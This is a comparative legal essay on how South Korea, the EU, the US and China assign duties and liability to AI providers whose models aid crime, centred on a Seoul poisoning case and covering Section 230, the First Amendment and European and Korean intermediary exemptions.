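# Provider Duties When AI Models Aid Crime: South Korea, the European Union, the United States and China Compared

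## What a misuse duty is, and the Seoul poisoning case

A misuse duty is a legal duty on the company behind an AI model concerning crimes that other people may commit with the model. Sellers of firearms, chemicals and medicines have long had comparable duties. Such duties are a poor fit for general-purpose AI models, because the same model helps with homework, drafts contracts and explains the risks of medicines, and the company usually knows nothing about the user. South Korea, the European Union, the United States and China have all begun to impose such duties on AI companies, at different points and under different authorities.

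### Who does what between training and crime

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in the EU's AI Act, which covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Language models are general because of how they are trained. Developers hide words in very large amounts of text and have the model fill in the blanks, and the model acquires an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on. A credit-scoring system, by contrast, has one task, so a regulator can check how well it performs that task and whom it disadvantages.

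Wang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models make poor regulatory targets. Harm arises from the details of each use, which a rule aimed at the model has to ignore. Regulators then fall back on technical properties such as size, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses instead. This is practical for hiring or lending, where there is an employer or a bank to regulate. It helps less with crime, because the law already forbids poisoning people, and someone who does it anyway will not comply with further requirements such as impact assessments. The remaining question is how much of the work of prevention should fall on the companies that develop and supply the models.

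The three parties that matter most are the provider, the deployer and the user. The provider develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. The deployer uses a provider's model in its own work or product, as a pharmacy chain would if it built an advice service on one. The user is the person who types the request. One company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is because it runs ChatGPT itself.

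Misuse means using a model to commit or prepare a crime. It includes asking the model for information to help with a crime and instructing an AI agent to break into a computer. It excludes a chatbot giving bad advice to an honest patient, which is a product fault that involves no criminal. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder to commit or easier to detect. Who can apply a safeguard depends on the stage at which it is applied.

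| Stage | Who controls it | What that party can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider | Remove dangerous material from the training data; train the model to refuse certain requests |
| Release | Provider | Test for dangerous abilities; decide whether to host the model or publish its parameters |
| Product | Deployer, or the provider if it runs its own service | Limit the product to certain topics or users; add filters |
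| Conversation | Whoever hosts the model | Block answers, monitor conversations, ban accounts, alert the police |
| Crime | User | Police, pharmacists and bystanders may still intervene; the provider mostly cannot |

The provider has the most control over the model at the top of the table, before anyone knows of a particular crime. If the provider ever learns of a crime, it does so in the conversation. The provider of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can act only during training and when deciding whether to release the model.

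### Duties before harm and liability after it

When an AI model has helped a criminal, a legal system must decide whether to shield the model's provider from claims over what passes through its service. If it doesn't, courts need a test for when the provider is liable for harm, either as a party to the crime or as a careless maker of a product. Legislators can also set duties that apply before any harm occurs. Someone needs the power to enforce these rules against a provider that may have no office in the country.

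Regulation sets the duties that apply before harm occurs. They bind every company in a class from the day they apply, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A company breaches them by skipping a required step, such as a risk assessment, or by allowing something the rules forbid. The regulator typically responds with an order or a fine, and a victim may get nothing.

Liability after harm can arise once someone has been injured. In a criminal case, the state must normally prove a guilty state of mind before the court can punish the defendant. In a civil case, the injured person or their family seeks compensation, and it is often enough to prove carelessness that contributed to the injury. This liability is separate from regulatory compliance, so a provider can file every document a regulator requires and still lose a lawsuit, or neglect its filings for years without injuring anyone.

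The two overlap when a plaintiff sues for a preventive order. Jeong Seung-pil's *Lawsuits over Hacking and Other AI Accidents Are Active in the US* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has safeguards that an outside body has approved. Such an order would be close to a licensing scheme imposed by a court.

Who makes and enforces the law differs a good deal:

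- In South Korea the National Assembly passes the statutes, among them an AI Basic Act in force since January 2026; the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces that act, while police, prosecutors and courts apply the criminal law.
- In the European Union the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments adopt the AI Act and similar regulations, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and criminal law stays largely with the member states.
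- In the United States Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so states legislate and much of the enforcement falls to state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (the federal consumer-protection agency) and private plaintiffs.
- In China the National People's Congress passes the framework laws, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, together with other ministries, writes and enforces the detailed rules for generative AI services.

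### The Gangbuk motel killings

The following sections refer throughout to a case from Gangbuk, a district in northern Seoul. The defendant, Kim So-young, was 20 when the court sentenced her. In December 2025, she gave a man she was dating a drugged drink in a café car park outside the city (Korea Herald, *Suspect used ChatGPT in planning drug killings in South Korea*, published in The Star, 2026). He lost consciousness but survived. On the evening of 28 January 2026, she entered a motel with another man and left alone about two hours later. He was dead by the next evening. A third man died after he and Kim checked into a different motel on 9 February. Kim admitted putting her own prescription medicine in the drinks but denied intending to kill anyone.

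Police at first treated the case as injury resulting in death, the charge for someone who intends to hurt a person and kills without intending to. Then they examined the ChatGPT records on Kim's phone. She had asked what happens when a person takes certain substances together and how much would be dangerous. *'Could it kill someone?'* (Gioino, 2026) also quotes her asking whether it could be fatal and whether it could kill someone. On 19 February the police sent her to prosecutors on murder charges. They also had evidence from outside the chats. *Woman in Her 20s Accused in Motel Serial Killings Repeatedly Asked ChatGPT* (Financial News, 2026) reports that investigators found Kim mixed a considerably stronger drink after her first victim woke up.

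Prosecutors indicted her in March over these three men, and in April over three others they accused her of injuring in a similar way.

The judgment contains a longer record of the chats. *The Inner Thoughts 'Motel Killer' Kim So-young Left in ChatGPT* (Na, 2026) summarises it from a broadcast by the Korean network SBS. Just after an ambulance took the December victim to hospital, Kim asked whether particular medicines would show up in a drug test. When he recovered and said he would go to the police, she wrote, in substance, that she had been prescribed such medicines and had committed many crimes, and asked whether the police would suspect her. In January, before she met another victim, she asked whether people die from taking too much of a medicine, and ChatGPT answered that in the worst case they can. She also asked what sentence a person gets for causing a death by negligence or for abandoning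 someone. That same day she left an unconscious man in a motel room, and he died.

On 27 August 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced Kim to life imprisonment for murdering two men and injuring three others, with 30 years of electronic monitoring if she is ever released. It acquitted her of injuring a fourth man. Kim said in her defence that a past sexual assault had left her afraid of men and that she only wanted to put the men to sleep so they would not touch her. The judges found no sign in her text messages that the men had tried to assault her, and concluded that her main motive was petty greed. *Why Did Kim So-young Drug the Men?* (Seo, 2026), an account of the 108-page judgment, mentions that one victim ordered 68,000 won (about $50) of fried chicken at her request before she drugged him. It also reports that she moved 55,000 won out of another victim's account by pressing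 his finger to his phone while he was unconscious.

The chats were evidence of intent. Under Korean law, a killing is murder if the killer foresaw death as a possible result and accepted it, even without wishing for it. Kim Dong-hyun (2026), in *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life*, reports that the court found the defendant's questions about the danger of an overdose pointed to an intent to injure. On the murders, it found that she had sufficiently foreseen the deaths and accepted them. Lee Ung-hyuk, a professor of police studies whom Na quotes, compared the chat log to a mirror of her mind.

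Investigators believed Kim had known the risk throughout. The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026) reports that the judges accepted she may not have known at first that the drinks could kill, but found that she learned it later from ChatGPT and other platforms. ChatGPT's answer was true and worked as a warning, but it also supplied part of the knowledge that made her guilty of murder. Any argument that OpenAI is to blame for the deaths has to account for the likelihood that she could have found the same information elsewhere.

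Kim appealed on 28 August, and the prosecutors, who had asked for the death penalty, appealed on 2 September. Park (2026), in *Prosecutors Appeal Kim So-young's Life Sentence*, reports that they objected to the partial acquittal and considered the sentence too light. Kim's lawyers again denied the charges at the first appeal hearing on 21 October, and the appeal court planned to finish hearing arguments in December, according to Edaily's *First Appeal Hearing for Kim So-young* (2026). The findings about her intent are therefore not final.

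### A newspaper repeats the questions

Three days after the police announced the murder charge, the Korean newspaper Financial News put similar questions to ChatGPT and to HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean internet company Naver. Its article, *AI Misuse Becomes Reality* (2026), reported that both gave concrete answers about the risks and about how death could occur. The reporter used none of the usual tricks for getting past a filter, such as claiming to be a researcher. The newspaper judged the answers clear enough for a person without special knowledge to act on, and some matched the method that the police attributed to Kim.

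The article describes a reporter's spot check. It gives no count of attempts and no comparison with a search engine or the leaflet in a medicine box, so it cannot show that a chatbot told Kim anything she could not have learned elsewhere. But it suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, since a domestic competitor's model behaved in much the same way.

The experts in the article disagreed, at least about how feasible a remedy is. Lee Yoon-ho, an emeritus professor of criminal justice at Dongguk University, wanted systems that keep harmful content out of answers. Other experts saw no quick way to train a model to recognise a user's intent, and noted that a user can lie about it. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University said companies neglect safeguards because they raise costs and can make the model perform worse. According to the article, police were asking OpenAI for user data more and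 more often.

### Why the case is hard

A patient with a new prescription, a parent who has found an empty packet, or a crime novelist might innocently ask any of the questions about danger. For most of them, the right answer is the one Kim got. A model that refused to answer would withhold a safety warning from far more people than it would hinder in committing a crime. OpenAI took roughly this position in March, when a spokesperson told Gioino that the questions followed a factual line. Gioino explains that they would not set off an alarm the way a statement about self-harm would.

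That comment came six months before the fuller chats became public, and they weaken it. A question about drug tests, a remark about having committed many crimes and a question about the penalty for causing a death look more suspicious together than separately. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Gioino that no guardrail exists to stop a person from asking such a series of questions. Whether one could have worked here depends on whether the monitoring system would have connected separate conversations, and on how many frightened or curious people it would have flagged along with Kim. Nobody has published a figure for how many people it would have flagged.

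The harm was also ordinary. Much of the recent law on the most capable models is aimed at catastrophes, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and some of it applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Two deaths from prescription medicine are far smaller in scale than such catastrophes, and the information involved was neither secret nor technical. The case also fits awkwardly into existing categories. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1399*, an automated classifier reasonably put it under malicious use by a human, but then filed it in the subcategory for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

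OpenAI is an American company, while the victims, the defendant and the court were all in Korea. This made little difference to the murder case, because the police had the chats on Kim's phone, but it would matter to anyone in Korea who wanted to fine OpenAI or make it change its product. Korean authorities can easily act against Naver, whose model gave similar answers.

Prosecutors charged only Kim. The bereaved family's civil claim is also against her, and Seoul Shinmun's *The Claim 'Motel Killer' Kim So-young Put Forward* (2026) reports that she asked for lower damages. No Korean prosecution, regulatory action or lawsuit against OpenAI over the killings was publicly known by early December 2026, though an unannounced complaint or inquiry may exist. One possible reason is that the most obvious accusation, that the company should have alerted the police, has no basis in statute. The lawyer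 Jeong Ho-seon, in *OpenAI Suspended an Account over Gun Violence but Did Not Report It* (2026), points out that Korean legislation does not require private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime.

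## American immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. If the families of Kim So-young's victims sued OpenAI in an American court, the company could raise Section 230 as a defence, and a judge who accepted it could dismiss the case without considering whether OpenAI had been careless. But Congress wrote the law with message boards in mind, and a chatbot composes its own answers. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers those answers.

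### How the shield works

Under the main rule of Section 230 (officially titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), subsection (c)(1), no court may treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". That term means roughly "author", and subsection (f)(3) defines it to cover anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. A newspaper is therefore the author of the articles on its website, but only the host of readers' comments. Someone libeled by a commenter can sue the commenter but not the newspaper. A separate rule, in subsection (c)(2), protects services that block objectionable material in good faith.

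Congress was reacting to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York case about an anonymous post that accused a brokerage of fraud. The trial judge held that Prodigy, an early online service, was legally the publisher of the post because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, a federal judge had cleared CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what users posted. A service could reduce its legal risk by moderating nothing, an incentive that the Ninth Circuit called perverse in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). In 1995, Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill to change this. *Section 230* (2019), a summary by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, traces the law's present wording to that bill.

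The text of Section 230 does not address a service that knows about a harmful post and leaves it up. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that situation in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats, complained to AOL and sued it for reacting too slowly. The court held that Section 230 barred the claim even though AOL had known about the posts, reasoning that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed, and in most American cases about user posts it stopped mattering whether the service had known about the post.

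### Who writes a chatbot's answer

Section 230 covers only information from someone other than the defendant. The argument against protecting chatbots is that a language model composes its answer after the user asks for it, so the company that trained and runs the model is at least partly responsible for creating the answer. That would make the company an information content provider under (f)(3), and Section 230 would not protect it.

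Cox and Wyden have both said that Section 230, the law they wrote, does not cover generative AI. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) said it "almost certainly" does not, and GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing. None of these opinions binds a court, and Reason describes the question as hotly debated.

Few dispute that the shield covers only other people's information, but it can be hard to tell whose information something is. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, compares two situations on X, the social network that has the Grok chatbot built in. If a user makes a fake war video with another firm's tool and posts it, X only hosts it. If a second user asks Grok whether the video is real, X's own system produces new information, for which the shield is much harder to claim. A single chatbot answer can contain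 both kinds of information. When a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, it is passing on somebody else's text, even if the model composed the next sentence itself.

Companies can reply that the user is the real source. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, point out that generated content depends on what the user puts in. This argument is convincing when a user dictates a false accusation and asks the model to correct the spelling. It is much less convincing when the user asks a question, because the user doesn't yet have the answer. The definition also covers anyone responsible "in part", so the company can still be an author even if the prompt makes the user one too.

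Another reply is that models only rearrange other people's text. The statute gives this some support, because its definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and summarising documents looks a lot like digesting them. But that definition determines who may claim immunity, and a company that runs such software can still be the author of the output. An article in the Daily Journal argues that the reply should fail whenever the model has produced a new falsehood. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across elsewhere.

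The Fourth Circuit considered a similar question in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a case about a company that compiled public records. Villanueva explains that the court denied the company immunity because its own processing had allegedly introduced the errors. An AI model's true answer drawn from medicine leaflets is harder to decide than an invented one, because the facts came from others even if the model selected and worded them.

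Providers can also argue that a chatbot is a neutral tool. The idea comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a Ninth Circuit case about a website for finding flatmates. The site made users answer set questions, including about their sex and sexual orientation, and housing groups sued it for discrimination. The court held that the site had helped develop those answers because it contributed materially to what allegedly made them unlawful. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users could write whatever they liked.

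In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the same court applied this to the case of a man who died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he had met on a discussion site. The site had recommended groups to him and sent him notifications. The immunity still applied because these features worked the same way whatever the subject.

A chatbot writes its own messages, whereas the site in Dyroff passed on messages that users wrote. This difference defeats Baran and colleagues' argument that a generative tool is neutral in the same sense because it functions identically whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. The material contribution test helps a judge decide when a service has altered someone else's text enough to share responsibility for it, so it is of little use where the service produced the whole text. A provider might still reasonably argue that a truthful answer about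 medicines contains nothing unlawful to contribute to, but that defence concerns fault and causation and does not turn the company into a host.

On the Gangbuk facts, Section 230 would probably not protect OpenAI from claims over ChatGPT's answers about overdoses, since Kim supplied only the questions. OpenAI could invoke it more plausibly against a claim that it should have noticed Kim's remark about having committed many crimes, because she wrote the remark and the Ninth Circuit treats claims based on a duty to monitor third-party content as barred. The families could answer that OpenAI never published the remark to anybody.

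### What courts have decided

The closest rulings concern advertising software. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal court in northern California refused to dismiss *Forrest v. Meta* under Section 230. It accepted that Meta might have contributed enough to the fraud to lose its immunity, because its software optimised the ads' appearance to attract more engagement.

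In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock that scammers promoted through ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta product that generates text and images to add to an advertiser's message. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the software would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but held that the wording was "still the creation of Meta" (quoted in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

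On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same type of fraud. Those plaintiffs had alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, and he held that Section 230 protected Meta against that claim. The plaintiffs in the other case, who said Meta had helped to write the ads, got past Section 230. The two cases had the same judge and the same defendant, so they come close to isolating the effect of authorship.

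Under one reading of Bouck, on Eric Goldman's blog, the shield covers text that a model copies from its index or from the user but not text that it newly generates, which would exclude most chatbot answers. But Bouck is weak authority. Seeborg had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, and he left open whether Meta's contribution had been large enough. On 11 June he dismissed the case on another ground. The plaintiffs' argument that Meta had helped to make the false statements had turned their suit into a kind of securities-fraud case that federal law does not allow under state law. Another judge dismissed two related suits for the same reason in July.

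Courts have disagreed about whether the shield covers automated systems. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, contrasts two appeals court rulings. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that the shield covered Facebook's algorithms when they suggested Hamas content to users. The Third Circuit held in 2024 that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child. The survey also cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal judge in California found that X had not lost its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. These cases concerned sorting or removing what users had posted. The firm calls the status of newly generated output an issue of first impression, meaning no earlier decision settles it.

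A procedural ruling has made the defence less valuable even where it applies. Thousands of plaintiffs, including school districts and state attorneys general, are suing Meta and other companies over social media features that they say encourage addictive behaviour in children. Meta failed to get all of the claims dismissed under Section 230 and appealed immediately. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a trial, so a company must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2016.

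This matters for AI providers because many of them are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A provider that loses its motion to dismiss there may have to hand over internal documents, such as safety tests and emails about a product launch, before any appeal court considers Section 230. Mike Masnick objected on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the law's main benefit had always been to end bad cases as early as possible. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did in Suddeth, but a defendant who loses that motion can no longer appeal immediately.

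Chatbot companies have so far done little to test whether Section 230 covers their chatbots' output. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI did not invoke Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. OpenAI won in May 2025 on ordinary defamation law, by arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact. The institute suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk an unfavourable precedent on Section 230 when it could win on other grounds.

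The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation after its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, and on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the claims go ahead. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she relied on existing defamation precedents at this early stage and put off the new questions about AI.

Two pending disputes could produce a direct ruling. In the first, three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, the maker of Grok (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). In the second, the family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. The family expects OpenAI to raise Section 230. Their answer is that OpenAI created and trained the model and runs it as an active conversational product (News4JAX, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court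 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### Crimes outside the shield

Even a court that extended Section 230 to chatbots would have to apply the exceptions in subsection (e), which depend on who brings the case and under which law.

| Type of case | Could Section 230 be a defence? |
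|---|---|
| Federal prosecution | No |
| State prosecution for sex trafficking, or for promoting prostitution where it is illegal | No, if the conduct would also violate the matching federal statute |
| State prosecution for any other crime | Yes |
| Federal civil claim by a sex-trafficking victim | No, if the conduct violates the federal trafficking statute |
| Intellectual property claim | No |
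| Other civil claims, such as wrongful death | Yes |

States normally prosecute murder and poisoning. If the immunity covered chatbot answers, it might stop state prosecutors from charging a provider over them, but federal prosecutors with a suitable statute still could. This matters in Florida, where the state attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI's role in the university shooting. Victims cannot avoid the immunity by basing a civil suit on a federal criminal statute, because courts have read the exception for federal criminal law as covering only prosecutions.

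Congress added the trafficking exception in 2018 and has not added one for AI. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have stated that the shield does not cover generative AI, in civil or criminal cases. Fortune reports that the bill stalled when Senator Ted Cruz objected. Proposals to reform or repeal the whole section are also common, but the list of exceptions was unchanged when the Ninth Circuit went through it in August 2026. If chatbots are already outside the shield, as most commentators believe, Hawley's bill would only have confirmed existing law, so its failure is weak evidence of what the law is now.

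### The First Amendment as a separate defence

A provider that cannot use Section 230 may still argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's answers. The amendment limits the damages that courts can award over speech, as well as the laws that legislators can pass. Unlike Section 230, it does not require that somebody else wrote the words, and it applies most naturally to a company's own expression. A provider that wanted both defences would therefore have to argue that the answers are someone else's content under Section 230 and its own expression under the First Amendment. It can partly avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information.

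Character Technologies raised a free-speech defense in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025, ruling on the company's motion to dismiss, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida agreed that it could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a sales restriction on behalf of its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

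The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects video games. Conway replied that the company had not explained why the words a language model strings together are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human still makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to such a model. The negligence and product claims went ahead.

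The ruling binds no other court. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the ruling's analysis cursory. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If so, most negligence suits would fail unless the plaintiff could prove incitement, which is speech intended and likely to cause immediate lawbreaking. An answer about dangerous doses of a medicine would almost never meet that test.

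Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* also reports a worry that, without constitutional protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may output about gender or marriage. The argument from users' rights is harder to dismiss than the comparison with video games, because someone who asks about the risks of a medicine has an interest in the answer even if no one meant to express anything by it.

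The same dispute has arisen in the Florida State University case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) suggests where First Amendment protection might end. The Fourth Circuit allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a handbook for contract killers after the murderer followed the book's instructions. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the motion that it intended to help criminals. An AI provider is unlikely to concede this, so a plaintiff would have to prove intent.

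## Exemptions that end with knowledge in the EU, South Korea and China

A conditional exemption protects an online service from liability for material that its users supply, but only until the service knows the material is illegal and fails to act. A complaint about a lie on a message board therefore puts a European service at legal risk, whereas under Section 230 in the United States it usually doesn't affect liability. South Korea and China also make liability depend on knowledge, though parts of their law read more like grounds for liability than protection from it. All of these rules are designed for services that carry material written by users, but a chatbot generates material itself.

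### The European exemptions

The EU's exemptions date from a directive of 2000 and are now in the Digital Services Act, a regulation on online services. In the final text, which the Council of the European Union published, each exemption covers a different technical service:

- Article 4 covers a "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, which transmits users' information or connects them to a network. It must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains.
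- Article 5 covers caching, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery. The service must leave the information unmodified, and must remove its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal.
- Article 6 covers hosting, which means storing information for users, as social networks and cloud services do. The host is exempt if it does not know of illegal activity or content, or if it removes or blocks the content quickly once it does.

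Only the hosting exemption depends on whether the service knows that the content is illegal. An internet access provider stays exempt under Article 4 even if it knows that a customer is sending illegal files, unless it deliberately collaborates with the customer.

For most types of liability, Article 6 requires "actual knowledge", but in a claim for damages, the host's awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent is enough. Under Article 16, a complaint gives the host knowledge of a specific item if a diligent host could see that the item was illegal without a detailed legal examination. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a host does not acquire knowledge just by being aware that some users store illegal material, or by offering a search function.

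Article 7 lets services look for illegal content voluntarily without losing the exemption, provided they do so diligently and in good faith. Whatever they find still counts as knowledge, which gives hosts that don't want to act some reason not to look. Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty on services to monitor what they carry or to search for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still order an exempt service to end a particular infringement.

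A host that loses its exemption is not automatically liable. The exemptions only establish when a service cannot be liable, so a claim must rest on other EU or national law. A family suing a provider in France or Germany would still have to prove fault or some other basis for liability.

### Whether a chatbot stores its users' information

The Act defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service", and a recipient is anyone who uses the service. Part of what a chatbot company stores fits this definition, because users write the prompts and upload the files that it keeps in the chat history. If the company also lets users publish conversations or custom chatbots, it is doing much the same as any website that hosts posts.

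The model's answers fit the exemption poorly because the user requests them but does not provide the information in them. Recital 18 excludes information that the service itself provides, as well as services whose active role gives them knowledge of, or control over, what users provide. A provider could object that no employee reads the answers and that the model processes prompts automatically, which the recital associates with neutrality. As under Section 230, the argument is weak when the user only asks a question and the model supplies the facts.

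The other two exemptions do not help the provider, because both require the service to leave the information unmodified and a language model composes new text.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court similarly held in a copyright case that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. This first-instance ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

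Under Recital 15, if only part of a company's services falls under the Act, the Act's rules apply only to that part. The exemption could therefore cover a prompt but not the answer in the same conversation.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

Chatbots that search the web are harder to classify. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and that returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that this definition covers a service that writes an answer from what it finds instead of listing links.

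On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Creatives Unite's *Commission* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users there in the six months to March. It also reports that the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT being a "hybrid service", a chatbot that also searches the web. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk that its service spreads illegal content.

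It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only a fraction of ChatGPT's European users use its search function, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. The designation decision does not appear to separate the two. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which the Commission based on the app's social network and not on its messaging. They also see a case for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system". If it is left out, the duties that apply to a question about a medicine could depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering, which the user may not notice.

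The designation does not settle who is liable for ChatGPT's answers. Under recital 28, search engines can use the exemptions only to the extent that they qualify as conduits, caches or hosts. OpenAI could argue that the Commission accepted that ChatGPT is an intermediary when it called it a search engine. This argument would help the company with links and quoted passages, but would hardly help with an accusation that did not come from any website.

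### Russmedia and the limits of the hosting exemption

The exemption has become narrower even for material that users supply. In August 2018 somebody placed an advertisement on the Romanian website publi24.ro claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. The advertisement included her photos and phone number without her permission, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia, which runs the site, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Removing it that quickly would normally have been enough under the hosting exemption.

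The woman sued, and a Romanian appeal court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the exemption could relieve Russmedia of its duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled that it could not. The court found that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning a party responsible for how the data are used, even though a user had placed the advertisement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) concludes that marketplaces which use such data for their own commercial purposes must screen content before publishing it. They could hardly do so without checking every advertisement, which looks much like the general monitoring that Article 8 rules out.

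The court was interpreting the 2000 directive, but Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) connects the ruling to the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act. The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against applying the ruling to that exemption. Article 2 leaves data protection law unaffected, while recital 17 extends the exemptions to "any type of liability".

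The judgment weakens AI providers' exemption where they had the best claim to it, over content that users upload or publish. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) describes the case as one about the use of a person's image without consent. A service that lets users create and publish fake nude pictures of real people would be an obvious target for a similar claim. The judgment helps poisoning victims much less, because their injuries do not come from the misuse of their data. The advertisement in the case was also written by a person, so the court did not have to decide how the exemption applies to text or images that a model generates.

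### Takedown duties in South Korea

The main Korean statute is the Information and Communications Network Act (the Network Act). Under Article 44-2, a person can ask a service to remove public material that invades their privacy, defames them or violates similar rights. The service must delete the material or take another suitable step without delay. If it cannot tell whether the material is unlawful, it can block access for up to 30 days. Baek, in *Constitutional Court*, reports that the court upheld the blocking rule by six votes to three.

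Under Article 44-2, a service that complies may have its liability reduced or waived, but this is not guaranteed. Kyung Sin Park, a law professor at Korea University, calls the result a "deficient safe harbor" in the Korean chapter of a report on AI and free expression by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). Park writes that services have taken down many lawful posts as a result. In an earlier paper, *Intermediary liability*, Park argued that the article should have protected services but had instead become a way of making them liable.

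Article 44-7 protects the public as well as individual victims. It prohibits distributing listed kinds of illegal information, such as obscene material and information that incites or aids crime, and the media regulator can order services to remove it. BKL's *Korea Tightens Rules on False and Manipulated Information* (2025) describes an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The amendment removed true statements from the article's definition of defamatory content and prohibited incitement to violence or discrimination against people because of characteristics such as race or disability. Large services must now process reports of illegal or manipulated information and explain their decisions to both the complainant and the poster.

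BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026) sets out which services count as large. A service must average at least a million daily users and pass information among users, as social networks and video-sharing sites do. The decree excludes search services. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not pass information among users, so it probably falls outside these duties however many users it has.

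### The portal judgment of 2009

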